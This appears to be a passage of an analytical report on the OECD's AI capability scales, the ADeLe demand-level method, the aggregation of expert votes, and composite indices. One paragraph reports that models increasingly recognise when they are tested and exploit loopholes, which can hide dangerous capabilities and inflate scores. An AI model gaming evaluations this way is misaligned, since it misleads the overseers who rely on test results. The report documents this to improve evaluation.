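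Both rules have drawbacks. Under "all aspects", language would have stayed at 2 because LLMs reasoned badly, and an official would have seen the same number for GPT-4o as for Siri. One slow aspect could hold a rating down for years while everything else improved. Under "most aspects", the rating may leave out the weakness that matters most to a user. A law firm that reads "reliably interprets and generates correct meanings" needs to know that the experts gave this rating despite hallucination. "Most aspects" is probably the better rule for a five-level summary, provided the OECD publishes the level for each aspect beside it.

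### One rating, several systems

The two rules may be compatible if "all" applies to the field as a whole and "most" to a single system. The OECD says that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of that level, but adds that any specific system may lack some of them because of how it was designed, and that the scales reflect the general state of the art.

The example can also include an invented pet robot that moves well and has a consistent personality but is worse than the assistant at everything else.

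| Dimension | Assistant | Pet robot | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Social memory | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Identity | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Communication | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Affective skills | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Social perception | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Social problem solving | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Rating, all aspects** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Rating, most aspects** | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If different systems can together show all aspects of a level, social interaction is rated 3, although neither machine reaches that level alone. Whether that rating is right depends on how easily engineers could build one machine with the strengths of both. The OECD warns that lower-level capabilities in narrow applications may be hard to integrate into a system with general abilities.

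In social interaction, the OECD gave GPT-4o a 2, mainly for its memory, and AIBO a 2, mainly for its body. It did not combine their strengths when it rated the domain, which also got a 2. Taking the better of the two systems on each dimension might have produced a higher rating.

The creativity rating was based on the best system, AlphaZero, which earned a 3, while LLMs typically earned a 2. This gap is less certain than it looks, because the OECD's account of the creativity scale also describes novelty and surprise in recent foundation models, the large general models that include LLMs, before saying that most generative AI struggles to surprise. Because AlphaZero, a program from 2017, set the level, LLMs could become much more creative than they were in 2024 without changing the rating, as long as they didn't get past 3.

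Planning programs were rated level 2 in problem solving. LLMs fell short of that level in the kinds of problem they could handle, but they could take in a problem described in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability.

A reader who takes the profile for a description of one model will therefore make mistakes. The manager of a care home who sees a 3 in language and a 2 in manipulation may expect to be able to buy a robot that holds a sensible conversation while tidying a table. But the language rating came from chatbots and the manipulation rating from factory arms, and neither shows that a single machine could do both. If a new planning program raised the problem-solving rating to 3, the manager may also wrongly assume that the chatbot on the home's computers had become better at solving problems. An official who wants to use a rating for a purchase or a policy about one product should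 first find out which system it is based on. This is usually possible because the OECD names examples for most domains.

### Grading the tasks instead

Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaces much of this judgement with measurement, at least for LLMs. The team, from Cambridge, Microsoft and several other institutions, includes José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang Chen, who wrote the OECD's metacognition scale, for which the evidence came from a similar procedure. *Nature* published the paper in 2026, but the figures here come from the March 2025 preprint.

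The researchers first grade each question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five concern knowledge, for example of the natural sciences or of everyday life. The other two grade how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which can make a question harder without requiring more ability. A model may have memorised a common question during training, and it is more likely to make a mistake in ten easy sums than in one. Each question also gets a percentage for how hard it is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

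The levels are supposed to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, roughly one person in 10 to the power of *l* − 1 can answer a question at level *l*, which is about everybody at level 1, one person in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. The researchers got this rule from education statistics, by matching the knowledge levels to stages of schooling, and then extended it to the other scales, where it is easy to doubt. For example, they suggest that the Sally-Anne test might be a 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. By the rule of thumb, one person in a thousand should pass, but most five-year-olds do.

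The team had GPT-4o grade 16,108 questions on every scale, which produced 289,944 grades. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks, with about a third from MMLU-Pro. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 questions on one scale, so producing all the grades by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

To check GPT-4o's grades, five of the researchers graded a sample of 900 questions, with three people grading each question, and met to resolve the larger differences. GPT-4o's agreement with their final grades averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The researchers' agreement with one another before the meeting averaged 0.83, so GPT-4o applied the scales about as consistently as they did. Because all five graders helped write the paper, the check is less informative about whether outsiders would interpret the scales the same way.

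### From grades to a model's ability

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 LLMs, from small and old ones to GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. They calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences.
2. At each demand level, keep only the questions in which no other demand is higher. Otherwise a chemistry question might defeat the model through its arithmetic.
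3. Work out the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly at each level.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to those shares and find the point where it crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(*k* × (demand − ability))), where *k* sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. When demand equals ability, the exponent is zero and the success rate is one half.

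Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions left on the natural sciences scale, and its ability came out at 4.3. If somebody added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. This is the main advantage over an ordinary benchmark score, which mixes the skill of the model with the difficulty of the questions. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

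An ability figure implies much less reliability than an OECD level. A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half of the tasks at that demand, which the OECD would hardly call robust. How much easier the tasks must be before the model is dependable depends on the steepness of the curve, *k*. In an invented example, the success rate reaches 95% at a demand of about 3.3 if *k* is 3, but only at about 1.4 if *k* is 1. The curves in the study were steep for attention and for knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and flatter for knowledge of the social sciences. The ability figure alone would therefore mislead an employer. With the whole curve, the employer could choose any standard of reliability and look up the matching demand, whereas the OECD's "robust" standard can't be adjusted.

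A single rating would hide the different ways in which models have improved. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, social understanding. The finding about social understanding is tentative because only about 300 questions tested it. The grades also help explain why people have long disagreed about whether LLMs can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the second demands far more.

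### Predicting success on new tasks

If the grades capture what makes a question hard, they should predict which questions a model will get right. To test this, the researchers trained a simple statistical program for each model that used only the 18 grades and the guessing percentage for each question. For comparison, they trained a second program on the words of the question and fine-tuned a small LLM to make the same prediction.

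They scored the predictions with a statistic called AUROC. Given one random question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand grades | Fine-tuned LLM | Words of the question |
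|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks held back from training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks held back | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand-based predictor separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the fine-tuned LLM, but it took four seconds to train for each model instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. It did better than the fine-tuned LLM as the questions became less familiar. The word-based predictor did slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned clues that were only useful on the old ones. The demand-based predictor's probabilities were also more accurate throughout, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks, compared with four and twelve for the fine-tuned LLM.

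A government would mostly want to know about new kinds of task, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure. Predictions at that level are useful, but many are wrong. The figure also hides a difference between models, since on new benchmarks GPT-4o's AUROC was still 0.83, while o1's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Most leading models now reason in the way o1 did, so the lower figure may be the better guide. The researchers attribute the lower figure to a shortage of questions that are hard for the strongest models. They expect a more varied set to close the gap, but they haven't yet shown that it would.

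Microsoft reports that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The preprint's numbers for these models are almost the same, 0.88 and 0.87, but they are AUROC values for familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right. Accuracy would also be a poor measure here. A predictor that always forecast success for o1 would be 84% accurate, because o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly.

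### What ADeLe leaves out

ADeLe covers only text. It has no scales for vision, navigation or handling objects, so it couldn't replace the OECD's ratings for robots. It also excludes tasks with long written answers or several valid ones, because a machine can't grade them reliably, and this rules out most creative work. It covers social understanding and verbal expression only thinly, since published benchmarks seldom test them.

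The quality of the answer keys is another difficulty. The researchers asked GPT-4o to flag doubtful questions, and a person then checked 50 whose official answers it had given the lowest mark for accuracy. The checker agreed with GPT-4o in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and couldn't tell in the other 62%. Hard questions are the most needed for testing strong models, but their answers are also the hardest to check.

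There are few good questions at level 5 and above. When a model still gets more than half of the level 5 questions right, the data contain no point at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the researchers extend the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at a demand of 20. They give that assumed point half of the weight in the fit. Scores above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption, which makes it hard to compare two models that both score above 5.

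For future versions, the researchers propose a second set of descriptions, running from 5 to 10 and beyond, which graders would apply only to questions already marked 5 or more, so that old grades would remain valid. Other researchers can contribute new benchmarks, levels or scales through the *ADeLe v1.0* site of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already uses the demand grades for another purpose, estimating the risk of a wrong answer before a model has produced one. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using ADeLe to decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act.

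## Stating how uncertain a rating is

The OECD gives each domain a single whole-number rating and discusses any uncertainty in the commentary below the table. Language and vision are both rated 3, for example, but according to the commentary, it was unclear whether AI had reached level 3 in language and whether it had started to go beyond level 3 in vision.

The commentary doesn't treat every domain alike. For robotic intelligence, it lists things robots can't do but includes no doubts about the rating of 2. Perhaps the experts all agreed, or perhaps nobody recorded their disagreement. The OECD warns that many researchers may disagree with its judgements about the state of the art in 2024, but this warning covers all nine ratings equally, so it doesn't help readers decide which to trust.

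### Where the doubt comes from

Doubt about a rating can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. The most obvious is a shortage of good tests, as in creativity and social interaction. Even well-tested domains have gaps. The OECD's *Setting the stage*, the opening chapter of its 2023 study of literacy and numeracy, points out that AI researchers mostly test what current systems can nearly do and leave out tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. New tests would reduce this kind of doubt.

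Some tests measure the wrong skill, as when a counting question turns out to test vision. In the OECD's 2016 pilot, experts gave AI their lowest rating on a numeracy question about bottles in a picture because the packaging hid many of the bottles. Ten years later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still listed counting objects in an image among AI's weaknesses in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

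A sound test can also understate what a system can do, because the model may lack a tool it needs or the instructions may be unclear. A failure therefore shows only that the system didn't do the task under those conditions, while a success shows that it can, at least if it didn't cheat. Testing has also become less reliable because models now more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Scores can also be too high, because a model that exploits a loophole scores higher than it deserves.

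Vague descriptors can lead two experts who agree on every fact about a chatbot to give it different levels, because one requires it to meet "most aspects" of a description and the other "all aspects". Better wording might settle their disagreement, but more testing wouldn't. Experts also disagree about the facts, sometimes because one has read about a system the others haven't heard of. In that case, a conversation may be enough to resolve the disagreement.

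Finally, performance is uneven, both between systems and within a single one. Bengio and colleagues use the common term "jagged" for models that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Even a rater who knew everything about such a model would have some doubt about its level, because the level depends on which tasks the rater considers most important. In this case it is best to describe the unevenness.

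### What happened when experts voted

The OECD's overview doesn't give the experts' votes on the nine scales, but its earlier studies of the Survey of Adult Skills are much more open. Although those studies are long out of date on what AI can do, they are still useful because they record how a panel's opinions became a published figure.

In the 2016 pilot, eleven computer scientists answered Yes, No or Maybe for each question. Eleven also took part in 2021, including six from the first panel, and judged 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes how they rated their confidence that AI could answer each question, choosing 0% (no), 25%, 50% (maybe), 75%, 100% (yes) or "don't know". They had to imagine a research team with a year and a million dollars to adapt existing techniques, building one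 system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

The OECD borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts give their ratings separately, see how the group answered, and rate again until they agree. The experts filled in an online survey, and each then received their own ratings beside the group's averages. They spent four hours discussing the questions that divided them most. They could change their answers afterwards, but none did.

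To turn the answers into a score, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and ignored "maybe" and "don't know". It counted AI as able to answer a question if more than half of the remaining votes were Yes. The score was the percentage of questions AI could answer, out of those with a majority for Yes or No. The OECD then tried two other rules. One gave less confident answers a smaller weight, so that a 75% counted as three-quarters of a Yes, and the other also counted each "maybe" as half a Yes. The figures below come from the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* and *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*.

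| Domain and counting rule | AI's score | Questions with a simple majority | Questions with a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy (57): plain Yes or No | 80% | 54 | 48 |
| Literacy: weighted by confidence | 81% | 53 | 30 |
| Literacy: weighted, "maybe" as half a Yes | 83% | 54 | 42 |
| Numeracy (56): plain Yes or No | 66% | 53 | 18 |
| Numeracy: weighted by confidence | 67% | 42 | 3 |
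| Numeracy: weighted, "maybe" as half a Yes | 73% | 48 | 8 |

The literacy score hardly depends on the rule. The first two numeracy scores also look stable, at 66% and 67%, but the second is based on 11 fewer questions. Requiring a two-thirds majority would have left the OECD with between 3 and 18 numeracy questions, which it considered clearly too few. A score that barely changes between rules can therefore still have weak support.

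The scores for the hardest questions are especially uncertain because they rest on so few questions. Of the 12 hardest literacy questions, the experts reached a simple majority on 10, and AI could answer 7 of those (70%). They reached a two-thirds majority on only 7, and AI could answer 6 of those (86%). The stricter rule raised AI's score because it removed the questions on which the experts were most divided. For the hardest numeracy questions, two of the rules gave 40% and 25%, but those scores represent only 2 questions out of 5 and 1 out of 4.

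The scores also don't show how far apart the experts were. In literacy, the most pessimistic expert thought AI could answer 46% of the questions and the most optimistic 100%. For numeracy, the OECD added four specialists in mathematical reasoning to make a panel of 15. Five of the 15 experts gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%. On average, 62% of those who voted Yes or No on a numeracy question were in the majority, which is not far from an even split, compared with 78% in literacy. The OECD acknowledges that a single vote often decided whether AI could answer a numeracy question.

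Yet the experts were more confident about numeracy. Only 12% of their answers were "maybe" or "don't know", against 20% in literacy. Experts' confidence and their agreement with each other are therefore separate facts, and a report that gives only one can mislead. Leaving out the unsure answers might also have distorted the scores, since when four experts were unsure about a question, the other seven decided its rating. The OECD checked this by dropping every question with three or more unsure answers, which removed 23 in literacy and 10 in numeracy. The results were much the same, though AI did somewhat worse on the harder literacy questions.

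### Averages and majorities

The 2017 report instead took the mean of the experts' ratings on each question and then averaged those means over all the questions. If six of eleven experts are certain that AI can answer a question and five are certain that it can't, the majority rule gives AI full credit and the mean gives it 55%. If one of the six changes sides, the credit falls to zero under the majority rule but only to 45% under the mean.

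The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* gives arguments for both the mean and the majority rule as ways to combine expert ratings. The mean takes account of every expert's opinion. The majority rule ignores minority views, but its result is easier to understand because it is the share of questions that most experts think AI can answer. The mean can also be seriously misleading when a panel splits into two camps, because it comes out near 50%, which looks like middling ability even though few of the experts may believe that.

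The OECD's estimate of progress also depended on how it combined the votes. Under the majority rule, AI's numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, which the OECD considered implausible. The fall was smaller at the harder levels when the OECD used means. There was no fall when it counted only the six people who served on both panels. Their majority score on questions at Level 3 of the survey's difficulty scale rose from 54% to 93%.

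One of those six, the computer scientist Vasile Rus, went from an average rating of 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021. The rating fell because in 2021 Rus was imagining a more general system that would have to handle arithmetic problems as flexibly as a person does. Without the individual ratings, nobody could have told this change of interpretation from a change in AI.

The same difference in interpretation explains most of the split in the whole panel. One question showed a salesperson's logbook and asked for the travel expenses of the last trip, which meant multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts rated it high because engineers could train a system on many similar tables. Others rated it low because they doubted the same system could also handle the graphs, maps and pictures in the rest of the test. Both groups seem to have agreed that engineers could build a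 set of narrow programs to pass the test, and that general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

The concrete test questions left the experts little to guess about the task, but the experts still made their own assumptions about the machine. If experts could disagree so widely about a logbook, they could probably disagree at least as much about a descriptor such as "moderately pliable materials".

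The four added specialists received fuller instructions, and each had to describe a single system that could attempt the whole test. Their ratings still ranged from very low to mostly positive. In discussion, however, they agreed that AI couldn't yet pass the numeracy test but soon would. Their ratings differed because three of them counted the progress they expected during the imaginary year of preparation, while the fourth rated AI as it stood. The OECD concluded that it should shorten this period. The nine scales avoid this particular problem because they rate what AI could do in November 2024.

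### Twelve votes, printed in different ways

To see what a reader learns from each way of publishing a rating, suppose twelve experts rate AI in one domain. One chooses level 1, five choose level 2, five choose level 3 and one chooses level 4. In a second panel of twelve, six choose level 1 and six choose level 4.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 5, 5, 1 | 6, 0, 0, 6 |
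| Median | Between 2 and 3 | Between 1 and 4 |
| Median as usually calculated | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Full range | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Range without the highest and lowest vote | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Say AI has reached at least level 2 | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Say AI has reached at least level 3 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Say AI has reached at least level 4 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

**The median** is the middle vote. With twelve votes there are two middle ones, the sixth and the seventh, and in the first panel these are a 2 and a 3. The scale is ordinal and has no level 2.5, so it is more accurate to say that the median lies between 2 and 3 than to take the halfway point, as is usual. The median shows where the centre of opinion is, but not how widely opinions vary.

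**The full range**, 1 to 4, excludes only level 5. It depends entirely on the two most extreme experts, so a bigger panel will tend to produce a wider range even if opinion is no more divided. Leaving out one highest and one lowest vote gives 2 to 3 for the first panel. That range covers ten of the twelve experts and is probably the most useful short summary.

Anyone who reports a single level, including the OECD, has to break a tie when a panel splits evenly. If the rule is the highest level that more than half of the panel think AI has reached, the first panel's rating is 2. If half is enough, it is 3. In either case, an official who sees only the rating doesn't know that six of the twelve experts thought it too high or too low.

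Only the votes, or the cumulative shares in the last three rows, fully show how the second panel split. Its usual median and full range are the same as the first panel's. If an editor rounded that median to 2 or 3, no expert on the second panel would have chosen the printed rating. The 2021 numeracy panel was slightly less divided than the second panel, but much closer to it than to the first.

Cumulative shares also suit ordinal scales because they use only the order of the levels. A reader can see that the first panel is almost unanimous about level 2 and evenly divided about level 3. Their main drawback is that they need a reasonably large panel for each domain. The OECD's 32 authors covered nine scales between them, and a vote among three or four people is weak evidence of opinion in the field. The OECD's planned regular expert survey could provide larger panels.

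Published votes still don't show why the experts disagreed. Five votes for level 2 and five for level 3 could mean that the tests gave mixed results, that the descriptor was ambiguous or that the experts had different systems in mind. Asking each expert to name the main reason for doubt would take little effort, and the OECD could use the answers to decide whether to commission a test or rewrite the descriptor. The 2021 survey asked the experts to explain their answers, which helped the OECD find out why they disagreed.

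A range also needs an explanation of what it covers. In 2023, the OECD reported that AI could outperform between 57% and 88% of adults in numeracy. That range seems to come from the difficulty of the questions, because AI scored like Level 2 adults on the easier ones and Level 3 adults on the harder ones. It didn't measure disagreement among the experts, which was a good deal wider.

### Grading confidence

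The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, assigns a confidence level to many of its findings. Its authors judge the evidence to be limited, medium or robust, and the agreement to be low, medium or high. They combine these judgements into a qualitative confidence level on a five-step scale from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use a separate set of terms, in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

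For AI ratings, this kind of grade works best when applied to a statement such as "AI has reached at least level 3". The evidence on language in November 2024 might have justified high confidence that AI had reached at least level 2 and medium confidence that it had reached level 3. In creativity, where no comprehensive benchmark exists, the evidence for level 3 would be limited however many experts agreed. An outsider could roughly estimate the evidence grade for each of the nine scales from the OECD's account, but would need the experts' votes to judge agreement.

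The OECD's numeracy results are a good argument for considering both how much experts agree and how many are unsure. In 2016 the average majority was 74%, but about half of the questions had three or more unsure answers, and there was little research on the subject. By 2021 there was more research, the experts were more confident, and the average majority had fallen to 62%. The OECD suggests that the scarcity of information may have made agreement easier in 2016. A measure based on agreement alone would have made the less informed 2016 panel look more reliable.

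With one combined confidence grade, "low confidence" could mean either few tests or a divided panel. These call for different responses, so it would be better to state beside the grade how much testing was done and how far the panel agreed. Experts who wrote a scale may also be too generous when they grade their confidence in its rating.

### How the International AI Safety Report words its doubt

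Bengio and colleagues don't give levels, so they have to state their uncertainty in sentences. In the report's opening summary, they qualify many of their claims. AI agents can reliably complete "some" programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and adoption in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is "likely" below 10%. They consider it well documented that the criminal use of AI-generated content causes harm, but they note that there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

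Sentences like these can explain why something is uncertain, which a range of levels can't do, but they are harder to compare. The authors use both "could" and "plausible" to describe how AI might develop by 2030, and a reader may not know which word means a higher probability. For such questions, they also draw on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction.

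In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that the models might meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies hadn't shown that the models could do this, and a single level would lose that distinction. They acted on the highest capability consistent with the evidence, whereas the OECD looks for the highest level at which AI performs robustly. In the first panel's case, a ministry planning to automate a service should probably use level 2, while one worried about misuse might plan for level 3 or even level 4. A range includes the levels that both ministries need.

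### The case for a bare number

The best argument for printing one whole number for each rating is that people will read and remember it, and nine numbers fit on one page. Ranges might also make the profile useless, because all nine ratings are a 2 or a 3. If the OECD printed a range wherever there was some doubt, most of the ratings might become "2 to 3". A single number also makes the experts reach a decision that a range would let them avoid.

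If most of the nine domains can't be told apart once uncertainty is included, that is a reason to publish the ranges. Without them, a reader could conclude that AI is better at vision than at problem solving, based on a difference that may not exist. The OECD can still require each expert to choose one level, then publish all the choices.

Simplicity matters, but uncertainty stated only in the commentary tends to get lost when other people quote the number. This can happen even within one publication. The OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*, a chapter of the 2017 report, explores several ways of combining the experts' ratings. But in the report's executive summary, the OECD gives no range when it states that 62% of workers used the three skills every day at a level computers were close to reproducing.

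The OECD could keep the single number and add a column showing how many experts thought AI had reached at least that level, along with a word describing how strong the evidence is. It already does something similar for PISA, publishing a margin of error with each country's average score and a range of possible positions in the rankings. Most newspapers print only the ranking, but officials making decisions can look up the rest.

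## Whether the ratings can be combined into one number

The OECD publishes its nine ratings side by side without combining them. Anyone can combine them in a few seconds, but choosing a rule is hard because different rules lead to different conclusions about how much AI has progressed. The table shows the results of applying five common rules to the November 2024 ratings and to two invented updates, each raising one domain by one level.

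| Rule | November 2024 | If manipulation rose from 2 to 3 | If language rose from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Mean | 2.44 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Geometric mean | 2.39 | 2.51 | 2.47 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The geometric mean multiplies the nine ratings together, which gives 2,592, and takes the ninth root. Raising a rating from 2 to 3 multiplies the product by 1.5, while raising one from 3 to 4 multiplies it by only 1.33, so improving a low rating raises the geometric mean more. The ordinary mean rises by the same amount in both cases. The median rises a whole level when manipulation improves, because five of the nine domains would then be at 3, up from four, but it doesn't change when language improves. The minimum would stay at 2 until all five domains at that level had moved up. If robots became better at handling objects, a minister who asked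 how far AI had come since the last edition could hear "a full level", "about a tenth of a level" or "no change", depending on the rule used.

### Averages depend on how the levels are numbered

The mean uses the distances between the level numbers, and an ordinal scale doesn't supply any. Take two invented profiles covering three domains.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels reached | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 5 |
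| Mean, with the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Mean, with the levels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 6.33 |

The new numbers keep the levels in the same order, so they fit an ordinal scale as well as the old ones did. The lead has passed from A to B, although neither AI has changed. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) explains that any renumbering that preserves the order is equally valid on an ordinal scale. A conclusion that changes with the numbering therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

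Numbers that double at each step are plausible. By the researchers' rule of thumb, each level on the ADeLe scales is about ten times rarer among people than the one below. Numbering the levels by rarity (1, 10, 100 and so on) would give A a mean of 100 and B a mean of 3,337.

The geometric mean reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A still leads, by 4 to 3.17, when the numbers double from each level to the next, but B overtakes it if level 5 becomes 40 instead of 16. The median and the minimum rank A above B under any numbering that is the same for every scale. However, using either one assumes that a 3 in one domain is higher than a 2 in another, and the case of hallucination shows that the OECD's scales don't establish this.

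The published ratings avoid the worst of this problem for now. All nine are a 2 or a 3, so the mean depends only on the number of 3s, and a profile with more 3s ranks higher whatever increasing numbers the levels are given. This will stop being true when the first domain reaches level 4. An average could then look reliable for an edition or two before anyone noticed that its ranking depended on the numbering.

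### How much one ability can make up for another

With an arithmetic mean, a loss of one level in any domain cancels a gain of one level in any other, which is called full compensation. The OECD handbook shows what this can hide with two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Their means are equal, although life in the two places would be very different. The geometric mean separates them, giving the unbalanced country 2.14 and the balanced one 6. It also gives more credit for improving a weak indicator. One extra point on its second indicator would raise the unbalanced country's score by 19%, while an extra point on any indicator would raise the balanced country's by only 4%.

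With partial compensation of this kind on the OECD's AI scales, a fall from 2 to 1 in one domain would need a rise from 2 to 4 in another to offset it. The best-known attempt to use this method, the Human Development Index, produced some odd results. The United Nations Development Programme has published the index since 1990, combining life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 it added the three rescaled components. That year it began multiplying them, so that strength in one could no longer fully offset weakness in another.

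In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion worked out what the new formula implied. Zimbabwe had the lowest score of any country, 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fourth-lowest life expectancy. Because the formula multiplied everything by income, and Zimbabwe's income was so low, a longer life expectancy hardly raised its score. The index valued an extra year of life at about 50 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabweans would have had to live for more than 150 years on average for the country to catch up with the second-lowest scorer, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Members of the UN team replied that the index was never a complete measure of welfare, so nobody should read its trade-offs as the value of a life. Ravallion answered that the index does value one thing in terms of another, whatever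 its makers intended, and that users ought to be told.

An AI score built in the same way would have a similar flaw. If robots were at level 1, each advance in language would add less to the score than if robots were at level 4, even though the advance would be just as useful to a translator. The score would also depend on how the levels are numbered. If the OECD had numbered them from 0 to 4, one domain at the lowest level would make the whole product zero.

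If the lowest rating is used as the overall score, high ratings elsewhere can't compensate for it. Ravallion mentions a proposal by Segura and Moya to judge a country's human development by its weakest component, and the OECD's suggested mark of human-level general intelligence, level 5 on all nine scales, works the same way. The minimum is defensible as a final test, because a system that can't do some of what people do hasn't matched them, but it is nearly useless as a measure of progress. An AI profile with eight 5s and a 2 in manipulation would score 2, the same as the profile of November 2024.

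How much a high rating in one domain should offset a low one in another depends on what people want to do with the AI. A robot that helps patients out of bed needs a safe grip, and conversational skill can't replace it, so the robot is limited by the weakest ability it needs. A publisher who buys one program for translation and another for illustration benefits from each separately, so adding the ratings makes some sense. A security agency may care mainly about the highest rating. No single formula can serve all three, and the ratings alone can't determine which one to use.

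### Weights

A plain average still weights the ratings, as the OECD handbook points out, though it looks neutral because nobody has chosen the weights. Equal weights may simply hide the lack of a reason for any others.

AI is currently rated at level 3 in language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 in the other five domains. Any weighted average of these ratings therefore equals 2 plus the share of the weight given to the four domains at level 3. Equal weights give 2.44. A warehouse operator who put 40% on manipulation, 40% on robotic intelligence and 20% on vision would get 2.2, while a publisher who cared only about language, creativity and knowledge would get 3. The average depends on how much the person calculating it cares about the domains in which AI is already rated higher.

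Because the domains overlap, an equally weighted average would also give some technologies extra weight. LLMs set or shared the rating in four of the nine domains (language, social interaction, metacognition and knowledge), so nearly half of the average would depend on a single technology. Robots that move about and handle things account for two-ninths. If the OECD merged manipulation with robotic intelligence, the average would rise from 2.44 to 2.5 even though no machine had improved. If it had released its draft scale for consciousness and rated AI at 1, the average would have been 2.3, a drop larger than the gain from raising any one domain by a level.

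The usual way to reduce double counting is to give less weight to indicators that rise and fall together. The handbook cautions against doing this mechanically. In 2003, the share of European firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but a statistician might still want to count both because they describe different steps in adopting a technology. Likewise, language and metacognition ratings might rise together for years and still matter separately to an employer who needs a system that reports when it is uncertain.

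The weights in an average set trade-offs between domains, although most people read them as measures of importance. An official who gives language 30% and manipulation 15% probably means that language is twice as important. In an average, however, those weights let a gain of one level in language offset a loss of two levels in manipulation, which the official may never have considered. The handbook accordingly distinguishes weights as trade-offs, which both kinds of mean use, from weights as measures of importance, which need a different method of ranking.

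Ravallion's main complaint about country indexes is that they hide the trade-offs their weights imply. He calls a composite a "mashup index" when its maker can choose the components and weights freely, limited by the available data but not guided by theory or established practice. Gross domestic product (GDP) is also a composite, but market prices supply its weights, and economists have debated for decades when those prices are acceptable. Mashup indexes have no equivalent. In the Multidimensional Poverty Index, for example, the death of a child counts the same as the combined hardship of having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. Few people would propose that trade-off openly, but it follows from sorting ten indicators into three groups and weighting the groups equally.

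An average of the OECD's nine ratings would be a mashup index by this definition. Its hidden trade-offs between ratings would be less shocking but just as arbitrary.

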